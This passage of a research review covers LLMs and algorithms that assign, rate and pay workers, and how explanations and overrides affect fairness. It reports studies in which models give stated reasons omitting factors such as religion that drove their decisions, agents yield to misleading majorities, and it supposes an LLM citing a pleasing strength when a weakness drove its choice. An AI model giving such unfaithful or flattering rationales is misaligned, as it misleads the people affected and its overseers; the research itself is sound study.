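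For an employer, this means that testing a system on one task may not show how it will behave on another. An instruction to be fairer to humans could correct the bias in a system that discounts their advice, but worsen it in one that already gives them too much of the work. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) similarly argues that standard fairness tests don't cover the work of LLMs that score call-centre workers, because these LLMs judge long conversations in which a lot depends on context and intent.

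### Agents that give in to a majority

LLMs may also take part in team decisions on someone's behalf. Suppose each of the five people at the museum had an agent to argue their case, and Priya's agent read what the other four agents had written before choosing an answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent in roughly this position keeps to the correct answer. The agent answered multiple-choice questions after reading the answers and reasons of five other agents. The researchers had secretly told some of those five to argue for a particular wrong answer.

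One set of questions about race and ethnicity gave too little information to answer, so the right response was to say so. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, got 98.6% of these right when two of the five others were wrong, 66.8% when three were wrong, and 27.8% when all five were wrong. When the text contained the answer, its accuracy fell less, from 98.8% with two wrong to 71.7% with all five wrong.

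When the researchers lengthened a single misleading agent's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, scored about 10 percentage points lower on questions where the text contained the answer, and almost the same where it didn't. In another case, a weaker model chose the answer of one mistaken but more capable agent over the correct answer of four others.

Deferring to a majority can be reasonable. Someone who disagrees with five honest, well-informed colleagues is probably wrong, and the deciding agent had no warning that anyone was lying. Its instructions were also to base its answer on the other responses. An agent instructed to defend Priya's interests might resist the majority for longer.

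But the other agents in Priya's case could mislead hers without lying. If all four had read the record that wrongly credits her with last year's accounts, they would repeat the same mistake, and her agent might count it as four separate pieces of evidence. She would then lose her input control before she saw any decision. Her agent's reasons might at least tell her what had happened. When Ko and colleagues asked for explanations, one agent that had given in wrote that it was following "the majority of the responses".

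### How to test whether a rationale is faithful

If an agent admits that it went along with others, people can object to that reason. Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons usually include what drove its decision by changing one factor in the input, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the reasons mention that factor. At the museum, someone could change Priya's age from 58 to 28 and leave everything else the same. If the budget then goes to Tom and the reasons for both plans mention only accounts and calendars, Priya's age may have affected the decision without being mentioned.

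One changed answer is weak evidence, because an LLM can give different answers to the same question. Over many cases, though, random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so a clear surplus in one direction means that the factor has an effect.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this test and ran it on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The models decided whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. For each task, an LLM read 30 cases and suggested factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, the researchers then compared the models' decisions on two copies of a case, one with the factor strengthened and the other with it removed. They also checked the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

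They called a bias "unverbalized" if the factor changed decisions in one direction more often than the other, by more than chance would explain, and the model cited that factor in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 met both conditions on loans. It approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when their file included a sentence about belonging to a minority religion, or about 93 extra approvals across 2,500 applications. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as too great a concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would have found it reasonable.

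In hiring, the hidden effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. Hidden effects of gender or race favoured women and candidates whom the application identified as Black, often through their names. One model, QwQ-32B, also had a hidden effect favouring Spanish speakers.

These effects are small, and about a third of those the researchers detected across the three tasks have confidence intervals that include zero. Models also often mentioned the factor. In 83% of the combinations of model and factor that showed no hidden bias, the model had cited the factor too often for it to count as hidden. But the test counts any reference to the factor as part of the reasoning, even a remark that it played no role, so a model that wrote "gender was not a factor" and then favoured women would not be flagged for hidden bias.

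Arcuschin and colleagues built on 2025 work by Karvonen and Marks, who picked the factors by hand and also found demographic biases in hiring that the models' reasoning didn't cite. Other researchers argued that year that a model's written reasoning is worth monitoring on hard tasks because the model needs it to reach an answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* replies that reasoning can be necessary and still leave out part of what drove the decision. This seems right, and it applies even more to the one-sentence reason Priya received, which leaves out more.

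### When models admit to a bias and when they don't

Some models openly give questionable reasons. In the experiment with the two school groups, one agent gave 19 points to a member of its own group and took 14 from a member of the other. Its stated reason was, "I want to support my own group member the most."

Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Birds of a Feather*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was similarly open about its preferences when choosing other AI agents to work with. The researchers described six candidates as equally able and different only in personality. In 150 trials, the model chose the conscientious candidate 103 times and the open-minded one 33 times, including for every creative task. It never chose the agreeable one, although research on human teams links agreeableness to better performance. Its stated reasons matched this pattern. For example, it picked the conscientious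 candidate for "disciplined, procedure-driven" work.

The reasons these models gave may have been candid because the models had little else to cite. The school agents were told only which group each recipient belonged to, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was told only that the candidates had different personalities. A loan application includes income, debts and credit history, any of which can justify a decision either way. Real team decisions are more like loan decisions, since the museum's system has enough information about all five people to give a respectable reason for almost any assignment.

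If the LLM in the invented call centre favoured humans, its stated reasons might include that preference or a false claim that the humans had better scores. A reviewer could see the bias in the first case, and could easily expose the false claim by dividing time by accuracy. A vague reference to quality or customer trust would be the hardest reason for a reviewer to assess.

Even an alert reader can't detect most hidden biases from a single rationale. In the loan test, religion changed the approval rate by less than four percentage points, so it would have made no difference to most applicants, and those it did affect received a plausible financial reason. Similarly, Priya can check whether she kept last year's accounts, but to find out whether her age counted against her, someone would have to run the system many times with only her age changed. The museum could do that if its supplier allowed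 it, but Priya can only see her own assignment and press a button marked "Object".

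## Experiments with groups that receive one AI decision together

Only experiments with people can show whether explaining a decision or letting people change it makes it easier to accept. Lee and colleagues tested both safeguards on groups in 2019, using the food-sharing algorithm described earlier. A city office had asked them for a tool to help charities divide donated food. They put 71 people into 23 groups of two to seven, and each group divided snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 apiece. People kept what they got, so the decision had small but real consequences for everyone in the group.

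Every session had three phases in the same order. People first entered how much they wanted each item, without talking to each other, and saw what the algorithm had given everyone. Next they saw the rule explanation and a table of everyone's wishes and shares. Finally, they could change the division, first alone and then in a group discussion. They rated fairness after each phase. The researchers also interviewed each participant alone, so that nobody had to complain in front of the others.

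### How the explanation changed fairness ratings

The researchers split people by their first ratings. The "less fair" group includes everyone who first answered "somewhat fair" (5) or lower. The rows for everyone combine the two groups, weighted by size.

| Average fairness rating (1 to 7) | At first | After the explanation | After adjustment and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share: first rated fair (44 people) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
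| Own share: first rated less fair (27) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Own share: everyone | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Group result: first rated fair (28) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group result: first rated less fair (43) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |
| Group result: everyone | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

After the explanation, satisfaction fell among people who had been contented and rose a little among those who had been unhappy. Some of this would probably have happened without the explanation. If people's answers vary from one survey to the next, those who first gave unusually high or low ratings will tend to give less extreme ones the second time. The rows for all participants avoid this problem, and they show very little change.

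The interviews are better evidence that the explanation worked in both directions, because people described what had changed their minds. One had felt sorry for a group member who got two unappealing items, until the table showed how much he wanted them. Another thought she had received more than her share and, without an explanation, suspected that the other person was being generous to her because she was a woman. In fact, the other person had only wanted a few kinds of food.

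The same table could make people less happy with a result they had liked. Some who got their first choice had assumed that everyone else did too, and then saw that others had done much worse. The table also showed that some people had spread their points over many items while others had put them all on one or two. One participant thought that how people divided their points shouldn't have made such a difference to who got what.

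Explaining the rule didn't make people trust the algorithm or think the result was fair, but it did help some of them work out what they disagreed with. The algorithm multiplies everyone's points together and picks the division with the highest product. Suppose one division is worth 5 points to each of three people, and another is worth 9 to one person and 4 to each of the others. The products are 125 and 144, so the algorithm picks the uneven division. One participant had no objection to the rule until he saw what it did, because he would have preferred a smaller gap between the best-off and the worst-off. Priya, at the imaginary museum, might likewise agree that experience should count most until she loses the wall texts as a result.

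The explanation also shifted blame from the algorithm to the people using it. "If you feel it's unfair, that's your fault," one participant said, because the group had supplied the points. Blaming the users is partly reasonable when an algorithm provably meets its guarantees for the points it receives. It would be unreasonable if an LLM had misread Priya's wishes, but an explanation that mentioned those wishes could still make her feel responsible for the result.

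### Why people accepted a division they could change

Ratings rose much more in the last phase, by about 0.8 points for people's own shares and 0.9 for the group result. Yet only five of the 23 groups (22%) changed the algorithm's division. Lee and colleagues report that all the groups thought the allocation fair once they had been able to adjust it. But members who had first rated their own share as less fair still gave it only 5.22 on average, just above "somewhat fair".

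One reason for the rise was that people who tried to improve the division learned how little it could be improved. When they moved an item, the screen showed how many points each person would gain or lose. A participant who had got less than the others tried several changes that didn't help and concluded, "I guess there's not a better way to arrange it."

This would be harder to reproduce with an LLM. At the museum, Priya could try out a swap with Tom, but she would have no formula to predict its effect on the exhibition. The LLM could score every alternative, but the scores would come from the same judgement she was trying to check.

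Discussion also helped by bringing out reasons that the points didn't show. One woman wanted a particular item for her flight, and another member thought she should "definitely have that then". People also spoke up for whoever had done worst. One participant was touched when another member offered her two items to make up for her low total, even though she didn't want the items. This fits the view in procedural justice research that being heard matters partly because it shows people their group values them.

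The points could also discourage people from changing the division or complaining about it. In one group, a member who had received a single item wanted to give it to someone who valued it more, and both were happy with this. A third member pointed out that the giver's total would drop sharply. The receiver became uncomfortable, and the group left the division unchanged. In another group, a woman was disappointed with her item but found it hard to complain because everyone could see that she had ranked it second. Eleven people found it difficult to go against the scores, and the scores made it difficult for seven to express dissatisfaction.

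Lee and colleagues suggest showing less exact measures, such as circles of different sizes, so that people don't fixate on small differences. That might have helped the first group, but the disappointed woman's problem was that her own input was shown. A sentence such as "Priya listed the budget as her second choice" could cause the same problem for Priya at the museum, even if she listed the budget only because the form required two choices.

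The experiment can't show how much of the final rise came from the override. Every group got the explanation first, and no group later got the discussion without the right to change the division, or the right without the discussion. Since 18 of the 23 groups kept the algorithm's division, the discussion may have caused most of the rise. But people may also have talked more seriously because they could act on what they heard.

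The groups also had no boss present, had only a few dollars at stake and made only one decision. Lee and colleagues think their findings are unlikely to apply to neural networks, the technology behind LLMs, because nobody can explain those as a series of fixed steps. The findings that depended least on the algorithm, such as people learning why a colleague wanted something, seem most likely to apply.

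### Whether explanations help people understand a group decision

Lee and colleagues measured how people felt about a decision, not how well they understood it. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues tested understanding directly in a randomised trial with 271 people (*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, 2025). Participants saw made-up groups of five friends who had each rated ten restaurants. Four of the friends had similar tastes and the fifth didn't. Software then recommended a restaurant by one of three rules: the highest total rating, the most ratings above 3, or the highest minimum rating, which researchers call "least misery".

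The choice of rule matters a great deal to a group member whose tastes differ from the others'. If four friends give a steakhouse 5 stars and the fifth gives it 1, while all five give a noodle bar 3, the steakhouse wins on total rating (21 to 15) and on the number of ratings above 3. The noodle bar wins under the least misery rule, which compares each restaurant's lowest rating (3 to 1).

Participants got no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or the same sentence with a bar chart. They then had to predict recommendations for new groups, spot mistaken recommendations and work out what change would have produced a different one. They answered about 69% of the questions correctly without an explanation, 75% with the sentence and 70% with the sentence and chart, but these differences weren't statistically significant. The type of explanation also had no significant effect on how well people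 thought they understood the system. The trial was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it may have missed a small benefit.

The hardest questions were about what would have changed the recommendation. People got only 52% to 54% of them right, whichever explanation they saw. People need this kind of understanding to contest a decision. Priya would want to know what would have got her the wall texts, and she may not learn that from a sentence about why she got the budget.

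Waterschoot and colleagues think the explanations added little because participants could already see all the ratings and the group's previous restaurants, and learned enough from those. If so, the result may not apply to an LLM that shows people only its decision and a sentence of reasons, because they would have no ratings from which to work out the rule. The participants also didn't belong to the groups they were judging, and might have read the explanations more closely if a decision had gone against their own tastes.

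Even a fixed rule can come with a misleading explanation. Under least misery, the explanation was always that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant. This would be false if at least one group member strongly opposed each restaurant, because the rule would still select one.

An explanation may help a group more if one member can use it in an argument. *Better Together?* (2024) asked people with little knowledge of AI, either alone or in groups, to decide whether an organisation should use a particular AI system, before and after they saw explanations of how it worked. Many people felt more confident afterwards, but others became less certain, and some changed their decision. In one group, a member changed the course of the discussion by using the explanation of which factors the system considered and how heavily it weighted them. The study also describes a case of groupthink,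 so a group that has an explanation won't necessarily argue about it.

### Groups follow AI advice more than individuals do

A group might be more likely than one person to catch an AI's mistake, because more people are looking for it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* with 326 people recruited online. Participants read short profiles of real criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used to predict reoffending. Some participants worked alone, while others worked in groups that had to reach a consensus in a chatroom.

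The groups followed the program more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The first tendency raises accuracy and the second lowers it, and the study found no significant difference in accuracy between groups and individuals.

In the chat logs, members used the program's prediction as a starting point for their own and sometimes let it break the tie when they disagreed, which may explain why groups relied on it. The five people at the museum could easily do the same. If two of them wanted to change the LLM's plan and two didn't, keeping the plan would be the easiest way to end the argument.

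Groups whose members had more varied ways of thinking relied on the program less, but they weren't more accurate. Compared with individuals, groups were more confident when they overturned a wrong prediction, and their accuracy varied less with the defendant's race. The decisions didn't affect anyone in the groups, so they were acting as reviewers. Someone like Priya, who has a personal reason to disagree, may be less willing to let the software break a tie.

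### Choosing teammates or accepting them

People can also have a say before the team exists. *Shaping Collaborations with Algorithms* (Gomez-Zara, Kam and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of forming teams of four, using software that recommends teammates. In two of them, the software assigned people to teams, either at random or to make the teams diverse in age, gender, race and skills. In the other two, people had ten minutes to search for teammates and invite them. One of these ranked candidates only by how well they matched the search. The other secretly moved people up the list if they would make the team more diverse, which the researchers call a nudge.

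The 83 teams then spent 30 minutes designing a campaign to recruit volunteer drivers for cancer patients. Marketing and communication students, who didn't know how the teams had formed, rated the campaigns for creativity on a five-point scale. The table shows the average difference from the random teams.

| | Software ignored diversity | Software favoured diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Software assigned teammates | 0 (random teams) | −0.16 |
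| People chose teammates | −0.24 | +0.21 |

Teams whose members chose their colleagues with the nudge scored 0.45 points higher than teams whose members chose without it (bottom row). This was the only statistically significant difference between any two kinds of team, so neither kind differed reliably from teams put together at random. On this evidence, letting people choose their colleagues freely doesn't improve a team's work.

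People who picked their own teammates formed teams whose members were more alike in visible characteristics, especially gender. The nudge raised the invitation rate for recommended people of a different gender from 5.8% to 9.75%, and for those of a different race from 6.9% to 10.8%.

Members of the teams that the software had made diverse talked to fewer of their teammates. The number of teammates who named each member as someone they communicated with often was, on average, about 0.5 lower than in either the random teams or the teams that people chose freely. One member had wanted to share ideas but "felt like they would not have listened to me".

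Gomez-Zara and colleagues attribute the silence partly to people having had no say in their team. However, people in the random teams had no say either, and they communicated about as much as those who chose freely. Diversity doesn't fully explain the silence either, because the random teams were not significantly less diverse. Perhaps the lack of choice and the diversity together made it hard to start a conversation, but a 30-minute task gives people little time to overcome that.

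The most creative teams had a choice but didn't know what was influencing it. The researchers kept this from participants until the end, so the experiment doesn't show what effect an honest explanation would have had. It might have weakened the nudge. The paper cites earlier research in which displaying diversity scores or badges made people more attached to others like themselves. If an honest explanation had the same effect here, it would have made the teams less diverse and possibly less creative. That would be a real drawback, but people can't object to a nudge they don't know about.

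The analysis also left out 42 people who ended up working alone. When software assigns the teams, people are left over because the numbers don't divide evenly. When people choose their own teams, someone can also be left over because no team takes them. A study of team performance can easily miss this harm because people without a team have no team results.

### An LLM that speaks up for the outnumbered

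Some designs leave the decision to the group and use the LLM to change the discussion, for example to help a member who disagrees with more powerful colleagues. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 24 groups in South Korea, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", assigned at random. They told juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. The groups discussed whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The instructions encouraged seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bolder one.

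Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, an agent running on GPT-4o challenged the emerging majority after every eight messages, mostly by asking questions. In the other half, the agent did this too, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know the junior could do this.

The researchers expected the private channel to make juniors feel safer. It led juniors to participate more, but they felt less safe disagreeing and less satisfied than before. When the agent instead raised its own objections, the atmosphere became more flexible and juniors were somewhat more satisfied. If the researchers had measured willingness to speak up only by counting messages, the private channel would have looked like a success.

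Perhaps a protected channel makes people feel less safe because a junior who watches the seniors dismiss "the AI's" point learns that they would have dismissed the junior's too. The junior also can't defend the point without revealing who made it, and gets no credit if it persuades anyone. Lee, Hwang and colleagues warn that such systems may obscure human dissent or lead others to discount it.

Only about 12 juniors tried each version, and the roles lasted for one session, so these results are tentative. The agent's help was also limited. Juniors seldom got their way, and the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time across the whole experiment. The decisions had no right answer, so this doesn't mean that the groups chose badly.

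This is a reason for the museum to be careful with an "Object" button that hides who pressed it. If the LLM told the group that "a concern has been raised about the budget", Priya would avoid an awkward conversation, but she would lose the chance to say that she never kept last year's accounts, which would be convincing only if it came from her.

### An LLM that runs the discussion

That fact about the accounts is an example of what psychologists call a *hidden profile*, in which the information needed for a good decision is scattered among a group's members and each would choose wrongly based only on what they know. Groups often fail at such tasks because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

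Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether an LLM can help groups make decisions. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each candidate had ten ratings, such as one for publications. All three members saw four of them, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed to a different person.

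In two-thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 facilitated the chat. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or argue for another option when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. After each message, it scored how helpful each of these actions would be from 0 to 100, and it intervened only if the highest score was above 70. It was not given the candidates' ratings, so it could not identify the best candidate. Some of these groups shared one facilitator whose messages everyone saw, while in others each member had a private one.

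| | No LLM | Private LLM for each member | Shared LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Private facts about the best candidate that came out (of 6) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The gain in accuracy is large but uncertain. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with either kind of LLM (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). Only the shared LLM led groups to mention significantly more private facts. The private LLMs seem to have helped in another way, since their groups' members repeated widely known facts about half as often, after adjusting for how much they talked and how many facts they covered.

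The accuracy measure also makes it hard to tell whether groups judged better or just agreed more. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a two-to-one split in that candidate's favour counted as wrong. Groups with an LLM sent roughly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate, and their odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last holdout. That was useful here because members earned a bonus only if they all chose the best candidate, but it could do harm in a team where the holdout is right.

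Participants rated the shared facilitator as more usable than the private one. This may matter in a workplace, where people might wonder what a private assistant is telling their colleagues. About three in five participants with the shared facilitator received a message encouraging them to contribute, compared with one in four of those with a private one. No participant controlled another's pay, so the experiment can't show whether a junior member would welcome a public invitation to speak.

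Even with the shared LLM, groups brought up fewer than half of the private facts about the best candidate. A facilitator at the museum might ask Priya what she thought of the plan and still not learn that someone else had kept last year's accounts. Córdova and colleagues also tested an LLM that did not favour any answer. If the museum's LLM had drawn up the assignments and then led the discussion of them, its summaries might favour its own plan, and the group would also have to notice that bias.

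## Experiments with workers who are assigned, rated or paid by AI

Many gig workers and employees get their tasks, ratings and pay from software individually. Unlike a group that meets to discuss a plan, they may never find out what others get. To judge what explanations and overrides could add for them, it helps to know how AI management affects people who have neither.

### Lower pay without a loss of morale

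In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) hired 382 players to work in a workplace set up inside the video game Minecraft. Each worker had three ten-minute attempts at making an iron pickaxe, which takes several steps that players can approach in different ways. After each attempt, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. Workers couldn't talk to the manager or to each other.

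The researchers randomly gave each worker one of four kinds of manager. Some had a human manager, a player who had done well in training. Others had a human manager who saw an AI's suggested rating before deciding. The rest had one of two AI managers, neither of which was an LLM. One applied principles set by people about how quickly a player should progress towards the pickaxe. The other had learned from crowdworkers' ratings of videos of people playing.

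| Manager | Attempts rated "advanced" | Average pay per attempt | Change in perceived fairness | Change in motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29 cents | – | – |
| Human with AI advice | 31% | 26 cents | −0.31 | −0.04 |
| Rule-based AI | 1% | 18 cents | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| AI trained on crowdworkers' ratings | 1% | 11 cents | −0.41* | −0.14* |

*Statistically significant. The changes are regression estimates relative to human managers.

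The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than human managers did, and the study detected no loss of motivation or perceived fairness. The other AI paid about 60% less, and both motivation and perceived fairness fell. The lower pay may have caused this, or workers may have disliked the way the AI rated them. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Before starting, the workers had rated their own skill on the same three levels. If the managers had paid them according to those ratings, they would have earned about 28 cents per attempt on average, almost exactly what human managers paid. Human managers may have been generous, because they earned 50 cents a round whatever ratings they gave. Still, the researchers assigned managers at random, so the workers under the rule-based AI earned less than they would have under a human, and their questionnaire answers did not reflect the lower pay.

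One reason is that they saw only their own ratings and didn't know what a human manager would have given them, so they had nothing to compare their pay with. They also reacted less to disappointing ratings. Under human managers, workers thought an evaluation was much fairer when it matched their own view of their skill than when it was lower (a difference of 0.72 in the regression). Under the rule-based AI, the difference was only 0.31. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see an algorithm as having no intentions, so they don't take a low rating from it as a sign of disrespect.

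AI management may have harmed workers even if their morale stayed steady. When workers feel their pay is unfair, they complain, slow down or leave, which puts some limit on how little an employer can pay. If low pay from an AI doesn't feel unfair, that limit weakens, and the employer may take the lack of complaints as evidence that the system works well. Dong and colleagues call this a risk of "silent exploitation".

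The experiment could also have missed a real loss of motivation. The 95% confidence interval for motivation under the rule-based AI runs from −0.20 to 0.05, which includes a drop as large as the one under the harsher AI. The stakes were also low, because everyone received $7.80 for taking part and a 40% cut in the bonus reduced a worker's total earnings by only about 4%. People who lost 40% of their wages would have much more reason to ask why.

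Workers' muted reaction to the AI managers in Minecraft might not extend to an LLM manager. The Minecraft managers gave ratings without conversation, while an LLM can write to workers much as a person would. That could make a low rating feel more personal, or a friendly explanation could make it even easier to accept.

### What happens to the work

Dong and colleagues measured motivation by asking people about their enjoyment, effort, and sense of pressure and choice, which doesn't show whether they worked differently. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, looked at the work itself. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs and told each of them that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge the captions. The best 30% of captions for each photograph earned a dollar.

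People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions in less time, averaging 251 characters in 85 seconds, against 229 characters in 94 seconds for people who expected a human judge. Their captions were 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations worse than others of the same length, whether PhD students or an LLM graded them. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools such as chatbots (about 20% against 10%), an estimate based mainly on how often they pasted in text. That doesn't explain the lower quality, because captions written with outside help tended to be better.

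The bonus depended on how people compared with others who had the same kind of judge, so believing that ChatGPT graded leniently wouldn't have made it easier to win. Employers have a clear financial reason to use ChatGPT, which graded everything for $11.67, while the human graders cost $6,480. A firm that counted only characters would also have concluded that its workers had become more productive.

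In a second paid experiment, human managers who set a minimum output got more work out of people but lost some of their trust. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) paid 244 people a piece rate to position sliders on a screen. In some rounds, workers had to reach a minimum number of correct sliders or earn nothing. Either the manager or an algorithm decided whether to impose the minimum. Workers did more when the manager imposed it, but not when the algorithm did. Afterwards, each worker could send money to the manager. The researchers tripled the amount, and the manager could share it or keep it. Workers whose manager had imposed the minimum were less likely to send anything.

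The algorithm in this experiment decided at random. Workers knew only that an algorithm would decide, so the results show how people respond to the idea of automated control when nobody explains it. If workers had been told accurately that the decisions were random, they would probably have reacted less calmly.

### Which explanations gig workers accept

*Demystifying AI for the Workforce* (Yang, Lu and Cooke, 2026) reports an experiment that compared ways of explaining an AI's decisions to 1,107 gig workers who delivered food for a large platform in China. "Local" explanations covered one decision, like outcome explanations, and "global" explanations covered the whole system, like rule explanations. The experiment also compared factual explanations, which name the factors behind a result, with counterfactual ones, which say what would have to change to get a different result.

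Workers accepted decisions more readily when the explanation covered their own case rather than the whole system, and when it covered what would have to change rather than what had happened. These gains were smaller when an explanation did both. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overload, and a follow-up study with a simpler scenario showed the same pattern. Workers who accepted the decisions more readily also viewed their relations with management more favorably.

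*When AI Becomes Your Boss*, the researchers' own Journal of Management Studies summary, illustrates overload with a rider called Alex, whose rating has dropped. The bad explanation mentions a 15% increase in "latency" in the downtown zone and a deviation from "the optimal algorithm". The good one tells Alex to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. However, the good explanation covers both Alex's case and what would have to change, which is the combination that backfired, while the bad one only describes what happened in his case. The example is therefore better evidence against jargon than against that combination.

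Overload may also depend on where people read the explanation. Before their main experiment on loans, Yurrita and colleagues showed 58 people five kinds of explanation for a refusal. The most popular, chosen by 43%, showed both how each factor influenced the decision and what would have to change to get a different one. Only 16% preferred an explanation that gave just the changes. Those people were reading at a desk, while a delivery rider may have to read an explanation during a red light. Priya is more like the loan readers because her assignment lasts six weeks and she has time to read.

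Greater acceptance isn't always good for the worker either. An explanation of how to improve presupposes that the system rated the worker correctly. Suppose Alex's rating fell because the app recorded his location wrongly. The advice to accept orders faster would give him something to do and might well make him less resentful, but it wouldn't help him discover the error. To contest the rating, he would need to know what the system had recorded.

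### Telling workers how the platform allocates tasks

Mirbabaie, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency Fallacy*, tested whether disclosure makes algorithmic management seem fairer. They built a small work platform and recruited 234 people, just over half of whom did digital work every day. Each worker saw a loading bar while an algorithm supposedly found suitable tasks, and could then do up to three short surveys. One group saw how long each survey would take and how many points it would earn, a second read an explanation of how the algorithm allocated work, a third got both kinds of information, and a fourth got neither.

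| What workers saw | Overall fairness (1 to 7) | Fairness of rewards (1 to 5) | Fairness of information (1 to 5) | Workers who refused a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.76 | 3.48 | 3.17 | 6 of 60 |
| Time and points | 4.86 | 3.85 | 3.33 | 19 of 56 |
| How the algorithm works | 4.87 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 6 of 58 |
| Both | 4.95 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6 of 60 |

Showing time and points made the rewards seem fairer, by about 0.4 on a five-point scale. The rule explanation alone made no difference, even to how fair workers thought the information was. That rating rose significantly only for workers who got both the explanation and the time and points. Ratings of overall fairness barely changed. The researchers had planned for 280 participants, so they may have missed small effects.

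There was no allocation algorithm, and every worker got the same surveys. Yet workers who thought the allocation was fair most often commented that it had taken their preferences into account. "It matched my profile," one wrote. Others praised the algorithm's objectivity. The workers had come up with this false rationale themselves. The rule explanation also described a process that never happened.

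Workers might extend the same goodwill to a real platform. If its LLM gave the better tasks to people of one nationality, workers who saw only their own tasks might still assume that it had matched everyone fairly.

Workers could also refuse tasks, which is a limited form of override. About a third of those who saw only time and points refused at least one task, compared with a tenth in each of the other groups. A gap that large between the first two rows of the table would be unlikely to arise by chance, although *Transparency Fallacy* describes the number who refused as small and consistent across the groups. It seems natural that people who know how long a task takes and what it pays would be choosier, and some workers said they had refused because they were short of time.

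But workers who saw the same times and points along with the rule explanation refused no more often than those who saw nothing. The rule explanation may have reassured them, or the 19 may be due to chance. If the explanation did reassure them, it made them less likely to refuse but did not make the allocation seem any fairer overall.

### Explaining an assignment to the person who has to do it

Platforms usually allocate work to strangers, but in a team, explaining why someone got a task often means comparing them with a person they know. In *Effects of Explanation Types on User Satisfaction and Performance in Human-agent Teams*, Lavender, Abuhaimed and Sen (2024) studied this with teams of one person and one software agent. At first, neither had information about what the other was good at. Over several rounds, the agent divided the tasks between them, learned from the results and explained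 its choices. Some explanations cited strengths and others weaknesses. The researchers examined workers' satisfaction, motivation and performance.

At the museum, an LLM could explain its decision to Priya by citing a strength (she keeps accurate accounts) or a weakness (her wall texts were the least clear in the team). Citing the weakness might be closer to the truth and more useful if she wants to contest the decision or improve, but it is harder to hear, especially if Tom can read it too. An LLM that aims to keep people happy would have a reason to cite the strength even when the weakness drove the choice.

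Explanations that people like don't necessarily improve their work. *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023) tested 60 people who worked with agents on a simulated search and rescue task. Some agents adapted their explanations to the person's workload, performance or trust. This could make people more satisfied with the explanations and increase their trust in the agent, but it could also lower performance.

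Some systems explain an assignment only when someone challenges it. Zahedi, in *'Why Didn't You Allocate This Task to Them?'*, describes an AI that proposes who in a team should do what. Anyone who disagrees can suggest a different allocation, and the AI answers by showing why its own is better. For example, Priya could propose swapping with Tom and learn that the swap would delay the exhibition by a week. Most participants thought the AI's proposals were fair, and those who didn't found its explanations convincing and easy to follow. An earlier version, *'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'* (2020), reports tests in three allocation scenarios.

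This is closer to a conversation than a fixed sentence of reasons is, and it answers the question that people with a grievance ask. But the design guarantees that the AI can answer any challenge from someone who has less information than the AI about their colleagues' costs or the team's goals. In Priya's case, however, the system's information is wrong, because it credits her with accounts that someone else kept. A comparison based on that mistake could be just as convincing. The design would protect her better if it also let her correct the facts and then recalculated the plan.

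### Letting people shape the decision first

Input control can make an allocation easier to understand as well as influence. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people and a robot assembled puzzles together. In one version, people could say aloud how they wanted to divide the work, and an LLM turned their requests into priorities for the robot. The LLM interpreted every request correctly, and every participant recognised that their requests had affected the allocation.

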